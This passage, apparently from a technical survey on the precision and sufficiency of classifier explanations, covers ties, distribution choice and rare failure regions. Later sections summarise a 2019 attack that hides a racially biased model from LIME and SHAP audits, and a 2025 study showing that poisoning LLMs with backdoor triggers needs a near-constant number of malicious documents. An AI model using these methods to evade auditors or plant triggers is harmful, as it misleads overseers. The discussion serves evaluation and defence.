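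The only possible counterexamples left are ties, meaning matching inputs whose score is exactly t. Under the rule above, a tie gets the label 0, so it is a counterexample to a reason for label 1, as v = 1/2 was. If the explained input has label 0, a precision of 1 does guarantee that label on every matching input, because any counterexamples would have scores strictly above t and form an open set, which a precision of 1 rules out. With more than two classes, the same argument applies to the difference between the predicted class's score and each other class's score.

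This result covers neural networks built from ReLU neurons, because weighted sums and the function max(0, ·) are continuous. Two classes can tie exactly in such networks. In the two-input network that Gomes and colleagues use as an example, the first class leads the second by 2·max(0, x1 − x2), with x2 between 0.2 and 0.5. For the input x1 = 0.5, x2 = 0.3, if only x1 is fixed, the first class wins for every x2 below 0.5, and both classes score 1.0 at x2 = 0.5. If x2 is uniform on its range, the precision is 1, but whether {x1} is a sufficient reason depends on how the software breaks that one tie.

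We can remove the problem by requiring a margin, meaning that g is at least t + m with probability one for some fixed m above zero. The same proof, with t + m in place of t, then shows that every matching input has a score of at least t + m, so there are no ties. The score (v − 1/2)² fails this stricter test for every m because it gets arbitrarily close to 0 near v = 1/2.

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, measure distortion instead of precision, and the problem of ties disappears for a different reason. They fix the features in S, randomise the rest, and define distortion as the expected value of half the squared change in the score. Suppose the distortion is exactly 0, the score is continuous and the randomised features have full support. Then the matching inputs whose score differs from the explained one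 form an open set of probability zero, which must be empty. Every matching input therefore has the same score as well as the same label. This condition is stronger than sufficiency, and few useful explanations will meet it.

All of this requires a probability of exactly one. Suppose ten free features are independent and uniform on [0, 1], and the score falls below the threshold only when each feature is within 0.01 of a particular interior value. The set of counterexamples is open and has positive probability, as the proof requires, but that probability is 0.02^10, or about 10^−17. The precision is therefore about 1 − 10^−17 rather than 1, and nobody will detect the difference by sampling inputs.

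### Scores that jump

The second step of the proof fails if the score can jump. For example, a fraud filter might reject transactions with one stored combination of amount, time and location, and otherwise apply a smooth rule. A matching input that equals the stored combination then scores far below the threshold, while all its neighbours score above it. The set of counterexamples is a single point, which is not open, and any distribution with a density gives it probability zero. A margin doesn't help either, because the score can exceed t + m with probability one and still fall far below t at the stored point.

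A decision tree's score jumps at its thresholds, so the continuity proof doesn't cover trees or tree ensembles, but the same conclusion holds for many of them by a different argument. If every test has the form "v ≤ c" or "v > c", the matching inputs that reach a leaf form a box. If all sides of the box have positive length, the box has positive probability under full support, so a wrong label on that leaf lowers the precision below 1. The same holds for the smaller boxes formed by an ensemble's thresholds.

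Probability one may not mean every input when a box has no width. Dasgupta, Frost and Moshkovitz (2022), in *Framework for Evaluating Faithfulness of Local Explanations*, report an anchor for census data that includes the condition "capital gain at most 0". Recorded gains are never negative, so only a gain of exactly 0 satisfies it. If a tree splits at the same place, one side of the split is a single value. Under a smooth distribution of gains, that side has probability zero, and counterexamples there would leave the precision at 1. In real census records, however, a gain of exactly 0 is common, so that side has positive probability. A tree that tests for equality, such as "v = 0.5", can also create a zero-width box in the middle of a range.

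The stored transaction is an invented case. Real models with odd regions need evidence of their own, and later sections deal with them.

### Fixing a continuous feature to one exact value

The continuity proof began with a distribution over the matching inputs. On a finite space, we can get this distribution from D by dividing the probability that an event and the match both occur by the probability of the match. In the 2022 paper, Izza and colleagues write precision as a ratio of two counts of inputs and leave out continuous features. If u is continuous, the probability that u equals exactly 0.8 is 0, so dividing by the probability of the match gives 0/0.

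Replacing "u = 0.8" with "u within ε of 0.8" and letting ε shrink gives one answer, but other ways of shrinking towards the same event give different answers. For example, let u and v be independent and uniform on [0, 1], and let the label be 1 when v exceeds 0.5.

Suppose one analyst fixes u at 0.8 by shrinking the band |u − 0.8| < ε. The band is equally wide at every v, so in the limit v is uniform and the precision of fixing u is 1/2. A second analyst describes the same inputs with the feature w = (u − 0.8)/v instead of u. Except at the edge v = 0, w = 0 exactly when u = 0.8. But the band |w| < ε is the band |u − 0.8| < εv, whose width is proportional to v, so in the limit v has density 2v and the precision is 1 − 0.5², or 3/4. Both analysts use the same D and condition on the same line in the square.

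D alone doesn't determine the precision of an explanation that fixes u at 0.8. That value has probability zero, so replacing the conditional distribution there with any other leaves every probability under D unchanged. We therefore need a convention for choosing the conditional distribution. If D has a continuous density that is positive everywhere, the usual convention is to take the density along the line u = 0.8 and rescale it to total 1. The resulting distribution has full support on the matching inputs, so the continuity proof applies.

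Replacing the conditional probability with a joint one doesn't solve the problem for continuous features. In their 2021 paper, Izza and colleagues define a variant in which the probability that an input both matches S and gets a different label may be at most δ. They introduced it because it behaves well when features are deleted from S, at least for the discrete features they count over. The joint probability involves no division, so it is also defined for continuous features. But it would be useless there, because any explanation that fixes a continuous feature exactly has a joint probability of 0, however many matching inputs get a different label.

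Macdonald and colleagues avoid conditioning by setting the features in S to the explained values and drawing the others from a distribution they choose. This is well defined for every exact value, and if the drawn features have full support, the continuity proof applies directly. However, the drawn values don't depend on the fixed ones. In the sensor example, if we take v to be uniformly distributed in the data, setting u to 0.8 and drawing v from that distribution gives a precision of 0.2, whereas conditioning gave 1. The two procedures agree when the features are independent.

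Data don't resolve this either, because no exact value occurs twice in a sample from a continuous distribution. Dasgupta and colleagues prove that, on any infinite set of inputs, there are a model, a distribution and two explainers such that, with probability one, the explainers give identical explanations on every finite sample, even though one has an average precision of 1 and the other 0.5. Their experiments show a similar problem with discrete inputs. An explainer that highlights every word of a film review has a true precision of 1, because the full input is always sufficient, but their estimator gave it 0.0 because no explanation in the sample applied to a second review.

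Amoukou and Brunel (2021), in *Consistent Sufficient Explanations and Minimal Local Rules*, estimate precision for exact continuous values. They use a random forest and send each observation down both branches wherever a split uses a feature outside S. They then average over the training observations that end up in the same leaves as the explained input. They prove that this estimate converges to the true conditional probability as the data grow. With any finite dataset, though, the estimate uses observations with nearby values, so it describes a neighbourhood of the explained value rather than the value itself.

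### Intervals instead of exact values

If the precision depends on neighbourhoods anyway, the explanation can state them. Dasgupta and colleagues treat an anchor as a box that contains the explained input, with a range for each feature the anchor mentions. They compute the anchor's precision under D restricted to the box. As long as the box has positive probability, the calculation is ordinary division and requires no convention.

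The census anchor explains why a boosted-tree model predicts an income of at most $50,000 for a 38-year-old farm worker. Besides the condition on capital gain, it requires an education level of at most 9 and a census weight of at most 116,736. His own weight is 89,814, a value that few other records are likely to share exactly. The model made the same prediction for 1,655 of the 1,690 test records within the anchor's ranges, an estimated precision of 0.98.

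Intervals also simplify the continuity argument. If the sides of the box have positive length and D has full support on the input space, the argument doesn't require considering D on a slice. If an input in the box scored below the threshold t, nearby inputs in the box would too, and together they would have positive probability. A precision of 1 therefore means that no input in the box scores below t. The box contains every input with the explained values on those features, so the conclusion also covers the exact-value reason, again except for ties.

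A reason that fixes exact values can often be extended to intervals too. Suppose the input space is a closed and bounded box, the score is continuous, and fixing S exactly keeps the score above t on every matching input. The lowest of those scores is then above t by some positive amount. Small enough changes to the fixed values lower the score by less than that amount, so the reason still holds on an interval around each value. In the two-input network, the reason x1 = 0.7 extends to every x1 above 0.5.

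A rule with precision below 1 can be wrong throughout part of the interval it covers. Suppose u is uniform between 0 and 1, and a classifier outputs 1 up to u = 0.95 and 0 beyond. A rule that predicts 1 over the whole interval has precision 0.95, but it is wrong for every u above 0.95. Amoukou and Brunel define their "sufficient rules" to exclude this. They require the precision to reach the chosen level at every value in the box, whereas an anchor only has to reach it on average over the box. When the required level is exactly 1, the two requirements are nearly the same, because an average of 1 allows lower precision only on a set of values with probability zero.

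## How does the choice of distribution change the claim?

Two analysts can test the same explanation of the same model and get precisions of 0.95 and 0.2 without either making a mistake. The explanation fixes some features, and the analysts have to choose values for the rest to test it. If they draw those values from different distributions, they are testing different claims.

### What goes into the free features

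In *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, Bassan and colleagues sort sufficient reasons into three kinds by how they treat the features outside S. A baseline sufficient reason keeps the label when those features take one fixed set of replacement values. A probabilistic one keeps it with high probability when their values come from a distribution. A robust one keeps it for every value in some domain, which may be only a small region around the explained input. Only a robust reason whose domain is the whole input space is a sufficient reason in the strict sense.

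The probabilistic kind depends on the distribution, and three choices are common. Write R for the free features and (x_S, z_R) for the input with the explained values on S and the values z_R on R. The claims are then:

| Values of the free features | Claim |
|---|---|
| One baseline b | f(x_S, b_R) = f(x) |
| Uniform | f(x_S, z_R) = f(x) for at least a share δ of all possible z_R |
| Marginal | Pr(f(x_S, z_R) = f(x)) ≥ δ, with each z_i drawn independently from its marginal D_i |
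| Conditional | Pr(f(x_S, z_R) = f(x)) ≥ δ, with z_R drawn from D given z_S = x_S |
| Every value | f(x_S, z_R) = f(x) for all z_R |

The marginal D_i is the distribution of one feature by itself, such as the share of all applicants in each income band.

Baselines are common for images and text. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) catalogues how explanation methods remove features and lists two image methods, occlusion and RISE, that set the free pixels to zero. Most methods in the catalogue score feature importance rather than certify subsets, but they also have to fill in the removed features. For language models, *Feature Interactions Reveal Linguistic Structure in Language Models* (2023) gives a vector of zeros or a padding token as typical baselines. Checking a baseline claim takes one run of the model, but the result depends on the baseline. In the 21-feature example, {a} passes if the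 baseline sets every t to 0 and fails if it sets every t to 1.

Wäldchen and colleagues, Izza and colleagues, and Subercaseaux and colleagues all sample uniformly, which needs no data. Sampling each feature from its marginal distribution needs data but ignores correlations. The catalogue lists QII, a method for measuring the influence of inputs, as sampling this way. KernelSHAP, a popular way to score features, draws the free features together from the data, which keeps their correlations with each other but loses those with the fixed features.

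Wang and colleagues, like Amoukou and Brunel, sample conditionally, so that the free values fit the fixed ones. Anchors does not belong exactly to any of these groups. Amoukou and Brunel point out that it perturbs the explained input with its own sampling distribution, so an anchor's precision under that distribution can differ from its precision in the data. The solver-based methods check every value of the free features.

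Sometimes the user sets the distribution. In *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) use binary features and divide an input's probability by e^σ for each feature that differs from the explained input. A free feature then keeps its explained value with probability 1/(1 + e^−σ), independently of the others. This probability is 0.5 at σ = 0 and about 0.95 at σ = 3. The user picks σ according to how local the explanation should be.

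### One applicant, several precisions

Suppose a bank has records of 100 applicants with two yes-or-no features:

| | High income | Low income | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permanent job | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| No permanent job | 1 | 79 | 80 |
| Total | 20 | 80 | 100 |

The classifier approves applicants who have both a permanent job and a high income, and rejects everyone else. It approves a woman who has both. The proposed explanation fixes only her job, so the classifier approves an input that matches it exactly when the income filled in is high.

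- Under uniform sampling, the income is high half the time, so the precision is 0.5.
- Under the marginal, it is 0.2, because 20 of the 100 applicants have a high income.
- Under conditional sampling, it is 0.95, because 19 of the 20 applicants with a permanent job have a high income.
- Under the distribution of Koriche and colleagues, it is 0.5 at σ = 0, 0.73 at σ = 1 and 0.95 at σ = 3.
- The every-input claim is false, because the classifier rejects an applicant with a permanent job and a low income.

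At a threshold of δ = 0.95, the explanation fails under the uniform and marginal distributions but passes under the conditional one. Under the local distribution, the user can make it pass by raising σ.

Conditioning can also lower the precision. Suppose the classifier rejects an applicant who has a permanent job and a low income. If we again fix only the job, the precision is 0.5 under uniform sampling, 0.8 under the marginal distribution and 0.05 under the conditional distribution. The conditional figure is so low because his low income is unusual among people with permanent jobs.

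With many free features, the gap can be much harder to spot. In the 21-feature example, {a} has a precision of about 0.999999 when the t's are independent fair coin flips. Suppose instead that the t's record whether each of twenty machines has lost power, and that all twenty share one supply that is down half the time. The t's are then all 0 or all 1, with equal probability. Each t is still 1 half the time, so uniform and marginal sampling both give 0.999999. But if a is independent of the power supply, the conditional precision is 0.5, because only two of the roughly one million inputs that match {a} ever occur, and one of them is the only counterexample.

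### Same-decision probability and expected prediction

The same-decision probability, or SDP, is the conditional precision. The idea goes back to a 2012 paper by Chen and co-authors. Wang and colleagues pair it with the expected prediction, or EP, which averages the model's score g instead of counting labels:

EP(S) = E[g(z) | z_S = x_S]

They had two reasons to search for explanations with a high EP. The first was that the EP can be easier to compute. Calculating the SDP exactly is NP-hard even when both the classifier and the distribution are naive Bayes models, which treat the features as independent within each class, but calculating the EP takes only polynomial time for several pairs of classifier and distribution. The second was that the EP reflects how confident the classifier is. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.51 and 0.99 count the same towards the SDP, though a doctor may care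 a great deal about the difference.

A high EP also guarantees a certain SDP. Let the label be 1 when the score is at least T, let the explained input have label 1, and let U be an upper bound on the score over all matching inputs. Then

SDP ≥ (EP − T) / (U − T).

Matching inputs that lose the label score below T, and those that keep it score at most U. Their average score, EP, is therefore at most T(1 − SDP) + U × SDP. Solving for SDP gives the bound.

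With T = 0.5, U = 1 and an EP of 0.9, the SDP is at least 0.8. If we can also show that no matching input scores above 0.92, the same EP guarantees an SDP of at least 0.95. The bound reaches 1 only when the EP equals U, which requires the score to equal U with probability one. The bound is therefore of little use for showing that a label holds without exceptions.

Maximising the EP also doesn't always maximise the SDP. Suppose that with explanation A fixed, the score is 1 on 80% of matching inputs and 0 on the rest, while with explanation B fixed it is always 0.6. A has an EP and an SDP of 0.8, while B has an EP of 0.6 and an SDP of 1. A search for the highest EP would choose A, even though the decision differs from the original on 20% of the inputs that match A.

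### The 2021 experiments

Wang and colleagues needed a model of the data to condition on the fixed features, so they learned a probabilistic circuit, a network of sums and products that encodes a distribution and can be used to calculate many conditional probabilities exactly. They explained classifiers that were small boosted forests of six trees.

One forest classified handwritten MNIST digits as 3s or 5s, with each pixel reduced to black or white. The anchor algorithm's target precision was 0.95, but its explanations had an average same-decision probability (SDP) of 0.66 over 50 test images, estimated from 10,000 circuit samples per explanation. The paper's own explanations averaged 0.86 with the same number of pixels and 0.99 with ten pixels.

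This shows that a precision measured under one distribution may not hold under another. It is weaker evidence that anchors are worse explanations, because Wang and colleagues optimised their own explanations for the circuit and then evaluated both kinds of explanation with that circuit, while the anchors had been fitted to different samples.

Anchors did well on the other dataset, Adult, where the task is to predict from census data whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year. They averaged an SDP of 0.98 with about two features each. Wang and colleagues kept only 11 features so they could find the smallest logical explanations by brute force. These averaged 4.3 features, or 39% of the total. Two features, or 18%, were enough for an average SDP of 0.95, though the standard deviation was 0.08, so some two-feature explanations fell well short of that average. Wang and colleagues expected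 the difference in size between the two kinds of explanation to grow with more features or more complex models.

### Later comparisons

In 2022 Izza and colleagues made a similar comparison with a different judge. They explained decision trees and counted precision with all inputs equally likely. The table gives the average size of the smallest explanation at three thresholds, for three of their seven datasets:

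| Dataset | δ = 1 | δ = 0.95 | δ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 6.8 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| Letter (images of letters) | 8.2 | 8.0 | 7.7 |
| Spambase (emails) | 7.4 | 3.7 | 2.4 |

Tolerating a counterexample rate of 5% halves the length of the explanations for Spambase but hardly shortens those for Letter. The large reduction that Wang and colleagues found on Adult does not appear here either, although the models, features and distribution were all different.

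They also ran the anchor algorithm twice on each dataset, once with the training data and once with uniformly sampled data, again aiming at 0.95:

| Dataset | Features, training data | Precision, training data | Features, uniform data | Precision, uniform data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 7.0 | 76.8% | 10.0 | 93.7% |
| Dermatology | 4.8 | 32.9% | 13.1 | 87.2% |
| Chess endgames | 7.9 | 69.4% | 3.6 | 97.3% |
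| Texture | 16.5 | 32.2% | 17.5 | 31.6% |

On the first three datasets, much of the shortfall disappears when the anchors come from the kind of data the judge uses. Nothing improves on Texture, so a mismatch between distributions can't be the whole explanation.

Bassan, Gur and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Explaining Neural Networks for Business Process Monitoring*, define sufficiency with conditional sampling. They trained networks to predict the next step in a process, such as handling a loan application, and to output an explanation with each prediction. On event logs from banking and IT, these explanations were sufficient more often than anchors for an ordinary network. Because the training changed the network as well as the explanation, this result is better evidence about how to build explainable models than about which method best explains a given model.

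### Should inputs that never occur count?

A strict explanation can be longer just to cover inputs that nobody will ever submit. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* gives the example of a winged animal in the order Proboscidea, which includes elephants. If a classifier labels only wingless Proboscidea "land animal", a sufficient reason for that label has to fix both the order and the absence of wings. The order alone would be enough for anyone who knows about elephants. Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, show that ignoring such dependencies between features can also greatly increase the number of redundant explanations.

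The main practical advantage of a data-aware explanation is that it can be shorter. Koriche and colleagues imagine a loan approval whose strict explanation needs six conditions, including citizenship and the age of the account. Income and debt ratio alone might give the same decision for 98% of matching applicants. Wang and colleagues add that we may not care how a model classifies impossible inputs. The model's accuracy on test data is not evidence of how it behaves on those inputs.

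When a method keeps part of a photograph and replaces the rest, the resulting image may be unlike anything in a neural network's training data. Bassan and colleagues warn in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!* that the network's output on such an image can misrepresent whether the kept part is sufficient. To address this, they train the network on these mixed images.

The main objection to data-aware explanations is that nobody knows the exact data distribution in practice. *Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) notes that researchers therefore estimate the conditional distribution or assume a convenient form for it. In *Unifying Formal Explanations*, Bassan and colleagues say that approximating the distribution accurately is often computationally infeasible, and they use a fixed dataset instead. Either way, the guarantee depends on a model of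 the data, which may be no simpler than the model it helps to explain. The circuit that Wang and colleagues fitted to the Adult dataset had 14,828 parameters, while the forest it helped to explain had 255 leaves.

Errors in this second model matter more as an explanation gets more specific. Suppose the probability of any event differs by at most ε between the fitted and true distributions. The precision can then be wrong by up to ε divided by the coverage, because conditioning divides by the probability of a match. The two-feature explanations for Adult had a typical coverage of about 2%. If ε were 0.01, which would be a very good fit, the true precision could be as low as 0.45 when the reported precision is 0.95.

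The 30-pixel explanations for MNIST are a more extreme case. Under the circuit's distribution, their typical coverage was about 1 in 130,000, and MNIST has only 60,000 training images. Their average SDP rounded to 1.00, but there would be few or no collected images to check this against for a typical explanation of this size, so the average mostly describes synthetic images from the circuit.

Supporters of data-aware explanations can partly answer this with Amoukou and Brunel's random-forest estimate, which needs no fitted distribution of the features. The estimate removes the need for the circuit, but it is still limited by the shortage of matching records and still assumes that future inputs will resemble past ones.

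They can also reply that doing without data involves choices too. If the bank recorded income in four bands, and only the top band counted as high, the uniform precision of the job explanation would fall from 0.5 to 0.25, even though no applicant or decision had changed. This is a good argument against treating uniform sampling as neutral, but it is weaker against the every-input claim, which involves no probabilities and depends only on which values are allowed.

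Some critics complain that strict explanations cover impossible inputs, such as winged elephants. Defenders respond by adding rules that exclude these inputs, but most of the rules are unknown. *Logic-Based Explainability* describes a proposal to infer them, which makes the explanations partly dependent on data again.

The two sides also partly answer different questions. Suppose the bank's classifier approved everyone with a high income and ignored jobs. Fixing the permanent job would still give a conditional precision of 0.95, compared with 0.2 when nothing is fixed, so the explanation would name a feature the model never uses. Under marginal sampling, fixing the job changes nothing, and a minimal sufficient reason can never contain an unused feature.

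*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (2019) argues for the marginal distribution on causal grounds, in the related setting of importance scores. It argues that to find out what a feature does in the model, one should set that feature by hand and leave the distribution of the others unchanged. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (2020) concludes that the right choice depends on the application.

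That seems right for sufficiency too. Someone who has to predict the bank's decisions from incomplete records wants the conditional figure, and 0.95 is correct for her purpose. That figure would mislead an applicant who asks what decided her case. Bassan and colleagues point to the robust kind of reason for safety-critical systems, because any counterexample may be crucial there. The input from the failed temperature sensor was such a counterexample, and nothing like it appeared in the records.

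## Which models break a reason that is almost always right?

The sensor classifier and the 21-feature example are made up, but trained models also have small regions where they behave differently than they do almost everywhere else. Researchers measured several of these regions in 2025 and 2026. Most of the studies count a model's mistakes and don't test explanations. A mistake is not always a counterexample to a sufficient reason, so these studies are only indirect evidence about such reasons.

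### Rare combinations

In *What Accuracy Hides In Learned Transformer Programs*, Lee, Oozeer and Quirke (2026) trained small transformers, the type of network behind language models, in a restricted form that converts into readable Python code. In one task, the program reads up to seven symbols and writes, at each position, how often the symbol there occurs in the sequence. One program got every sequence in its random test set right, but a solver then found that it answers six instead of seven when given seven copies of the symbol 4. The code shows that the program counts the seven copies correctly but picks its answer from a list of labels taken from the training data, where no example had the label seven.

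The task allows this input, but random sampling rarely produces it. If seven symbols are independent draws from the six available, all seven match in one of every 46,656 sequences on average.

Lee and colleagues also ran a second program of the same design on all 335,922 possible inputs. It failed on 42, each containing some symbol six or seven times. If the label is whether the program's answer is right, and all inputs are equally likely, then the empty set, which fixes no positions, has a precision of 0.99987 for the label "right". It is not a sufficient reason, because the program still fails on those 42 inputs. Fixing three positions to three different symbols is sufficient, because no symbol can then occur more than five times.

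Adding training examples with counts of six and seven removed the failures. Five retrained networks answered all 335,922 inputs correctly, so the architecture can represent the right answers.

Long addition resembles the running example even more closely. A carry runs through twenty digits only if every column passes it on, which almost never happens with random numbers. *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges* (2025) tested models on at least 500 sums for each length of carry chain. Models that write the answer in the usual order fell to 80% accuracy on chains of twenty, while models that write it backwards stayed nearly perfect. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) reports a milder decline. Its models, all above 97% accuracy on random sums, remained generally accurate on sums with the largest possible carries, but did worse as the number of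 operands grew. Models therefore don't always fail on rare inputs, and their accuracy on random sums doesn't show whether they will.

### Why training leaves these regions open

Training adjusts a model to make its average loss small:

average loss = (1/n) × the sum of loss(f(x_i), y_i) over the n training examples.

If two functions agree on every training input, they have the same average training loss, whatever they do elsewhere, so the data gives no basis for choosing between them. The architecture, the starting weights and the optimiser determine what the trained model does on other inputs, and they may extend the pattern well or badly.

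Inputs that occur rarely affect the loss only slightly. If a region has probability one in a million and the loss is 10 on every input in it, the region adds 0.00001 to the average loss. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, attribute the rare failures of language models to this averaging.

Günther and colleagues prove that the data may reveal little about an explanation when part of the input space is empty. They divide a square into k × k cells and consider functions that are constant on each cell and average zero over the data. All the data lie on the diagonal, like the readings of the two sensors, so only the k diagonal cells have positive probability. The explanation comes from SHAP, which scores features by averaging the model's output over artificial inputs that mix values from the explained input with values from the data.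 The scores for an input x0 depend only on the cells in its row and column, and all of those except x0's own cell are off the diagonal.

The proof builds a function from two others:

1. Take any function g that gives the known prediction at x0.
2. Take a function h that gives the same prediction at x0 and has the reported SHAP scores.
3. Keep g's values on the diagonal, and copy h's values into the rest of x0's row and column.

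The new function has h's explanation and g's predictions on all the data. Since g could be any function, the explanation is compatible with any pattern of predictions on real inputs. This result depends on the empty cells, because if the data have a positive density over the whole square, the same SHAP scores restrict the predictions.

The same construction works for sufficient reasons. We divide the square into 4 × 4 cells, take an input x0 with output 1, and fix its first feature, u. The inputs that share this value of u lie in four cells, only one of which is on the diagonal. If the function outputs 1 in all four, {u} is a sufficient reason. If we change the output to 0 in the three off-diagonal cells, every input with the other feature in those three quarters of its range becomes a counterexample. Those cells contain no data, so no prediction on the data changes, and {u} still has a precision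 of 1 under the data distribution.

### Models built to mislead an explainer

In 2019 researchers showed that a dishonest developer could exploit this freedom. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, began with a classifier that decided by race alone whether a defendant was at high risk of reoffending. They added a harmless classifier that used only a made-up feature unrelated to race, and a detector that separated real records from the artificial ones that explainers generate. The combined model was

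e(x) = the biased decision if x looks real, and the harmless decision otherwise.

They tested the attack on COMPAS, a dataset of 6,172 defendants, using SHAP and LIME, another popular method that scores features by changing an input and seeing how the output changes. LIME ranked the made-up feature first for every held-out defendant, and the attack on SHAP removed race from first place for 84% of them. The version built to fool LIME still agreed with the biased classifier on every held-out record, and the version built to fool SHAP agreed on 91%. When the detector was too weak to tell real records from artificial ones, both explainers ranked race first again.

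A precision estimated on artificial inputs has the same weakness as LIME and SHAP, although those methods don't produce sufficient reasons. Fixing the made-up feature would give a precision close to 1 on those inputs, even though that feature doesn't determine the label of a real defendant. It would be impossible to prove this reason sufficient over every input, because real defendants with the same value of the made-up feature get different labels depending on their race.

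Later work supported the diagnosis and looked for remedies. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) showed, in theory and in experiments, that developers can manipulate a model's explanations by changing how it behaves away from the data. It proposed keeping only the part of an explanation that lies along directions in which real data vary, but estimating those directions takes a lot of computation for large images. *Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (2022) developed a defence for explainers that work by changing inputs. *SHLIME* (2025) repeated the comparison of real and artificial records and again found LIME's artificial records easy to distinguish from real ones.

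### Images that no camera takes

Image classifiers can behave strangely away from the data even without a dishonest developer. Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, studied a network that labels small colour photographs, each made of 3,072 numbers. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the network gave a chosen class a probability above 0.9. They found that many images made this way varied in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible directions, compared with about 10 for real photographs of one class. For a standard network trained on larger photographs, the figure was over 130,000 of 150,528.

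Many of these images look like noise to people, and the probability that a collection of photographs would contain them is zero or very close to it. If an explanation fixes a patch of a dog photograph, nearly all the inputs that match it look like nothing a camera records, so we can't infer much from accuracy on photographs about how the model labels them. Salvatore and colleagues didn't hold patches fixed, so their experiment doesn't measure how often the label would change with a patch fixed.

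Salvatore and colleagues also tested the network on small adversarial changes, which an attacker computes to cause a wrong label. The network's accuracy was 94.78% on unaltered test photographs and 0% once the attacker could change each number in a photograph by up to 8/255, about 3% of its range. They explain this by the size of the regions. If the images that a network confidently labels "cat" spread in almost every direction, some of them lie close to any photograph of a dog. Across 18 networks, those whose classes filled fewer dimensions were harder to attack.

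These altered images may have zero probability or just a small one, depending on what one assumes about photographs. The network's scores are continuous, so it also mislabels every image close enough to one it clearly mislabels. Together, these nearby images have positive probability if camera noise can produce any combination of pixel values, but they may have zero probability if photographs are confined to a thin set of those combinations.

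The 0% figure refutes the claim that all images within that distance of a photograph get the same label. It doesn't refute every explanation of these photographs, because the attacker could change any pixel, including those an explanation fixes. To refute a particular explanation, the attacker would have to leave its fixed pixels unchanged.

### Planted triggers

A planted trigger, or backdoor, is a pattern that someone has tampered with a model's training to insert, and it changes the model's behaviour whenever it appears in the input. The probability that an ordinary input contains a well-hidden trigger is tiny or zero. If the trigger fits into the free features and changes the label, an input containing it is a counterexample to the reason, even though the precision measured on ordinary inputs stays at or near 1.

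In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on 6 to 260 billion tokens of text that included malicious documents. Attacks needed nearly the same number of malicious documents at every size, so they could still succeed when those documents' share of the training text fell more than fortyfold from the smallest dataset to the largest. A trigger's rarity in the training data is therefore no sign that the model failed to learn it.

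### Poorly trained tokens

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and learn a list of numbers for each token. According to *Check Your LLM's Secret Dictionary!* (2026), "glitch tokens", which cause erratic output, appear too rarely in the training text for their numbers to settle.

Some under-trained tokens have probability zero in ordinary text. *From Where Words Come* (2026) describes reserved, unused tokens in one coding model and unused entries beyond the end of the vocabulary in another. Others have a small but positive probability. In a third coding model, 44% of the under-trained tokens came from variable names and their parts, which anyone working on code that uses those names might type.

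*GlitchPatch* (Tang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) tested every token in the vocabularies of ten models by asking each model to repeat the token, spell it and count its characters. On average, 14.88% of a model's tokens failed at least one test, with a range of 11.86% to 19.50% across models. Not every failure means poor training, because a model can miscount the letters of a common word, but only 15% to 29% of the tokens that failed did so on the counting test alone.

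These tokens also cause failures in ordinary tasks. For five of the models, Tang and colleagues tested 2,000 failing tokens each in questions about a named thing, copying and code completion. The models failed at least one of these tasks for 70.7% of the tokens. Given "fortawesome", the name connected with an icon library, one model described a game about building forts. It gave a relevant answer when well-trained tokens spelling the same string replaced the bad one. Such replacements reduced the average share of failing tokens from 14.88% to 2.27%.

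Suppose an explanation fixes an instruction such as "repeat this string" and lets the string vary. Its precision depends heavily on whether we count every token equally or weight tokens by how often people use them. If the model fails mostly on rare tokens, those failures barely lower the precision when we weight by use.

### What survives a change of distribution

A high precision can still guarantee something when the inputs change, provided they don't change too much. Let P be the old distribution over the matching inputs, Q the new one, and B the set of counterexamples. The old failure probability is P(B) = ε. Suppose that no matching input is more than κ times as likely under Q as under P. Adding up over the counterexamples gives

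Q(B) = Σ Q(z) ≤ Σ κP(z) = κP(B) = κε, with both sums over all z in B.

For continuous features, densities replace the probabilities and integrals replace the sums. If an explanation fails once in a million times and no matching input becomes more than 100 times as likely, it will fail at most once in ten thousand times.

The factor κ has to hold among the matching inputs. If a change makes no input more than twice as likely overall but halves the explanation's coverage, κ can be as large as 4, because conditioning on a match divides each matching input's probability by the coverage.

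If ε is 0, the failure probability stays 0 however large κ is. But no κ exists if Q puts probability where P had none, as in the sensor example when the second sensor breaks, and the failure probability can then be anything up to 1. If at most a share m of the new inputs falls where P had no probability, and κ holds for the rest, the failure probability is still at most κε + m.

In the 21-feature example, {a} fails only when all twenty t's are 1, so ε is 1 in 1,048,576 with fair coins. The table shows what happens when a stays fixed at 1 and the t's change:

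| How the t's get their values | κ | Probability that {a} fails |
|---|---|---|
| Fair coins | 1 | about 0.000001 |
| Independent, each 1 with probability 0.6 | 38 | about 0.00004 |
| Independent, each 1 with probability 0.9 | about 127,000 | 0.12 |
| Someone sets ten to 1, fair coins for the rest | 1,024 | about 0.001 |
| Someone sets all twenty to 1 | 1,048,576 | 1 |

In every row the failure probability equals κε, because no input's probability rises more than the counterexample's. The bound can also be far too high. If each t is 1 with probability 0.4, κ is again 38, but the failure probability falls to about one in 90 million.

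The second and third rows describe random inputs. A modest shift in each of the twenty features multiplies the failure probability by 38, and a large shift multiplies it by more than 100,000. So a precision of 0.999999 holds up fairly well under modest shifts, but not under a large shift in many features at once.

The last two rows describe inputs that someone chooses. A person who controls only ten particular t's still depends on chance for the others, so limiting what people can control also limits κ. A person who controls all twenty can produce the counterexample at will. Its rarity under P offers no protection in that case, because a larger κ offsets the smaller ε. The same is true of a planted trigger and of any other exception that an attacker knows about and can reach.

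### When nobody visits the region

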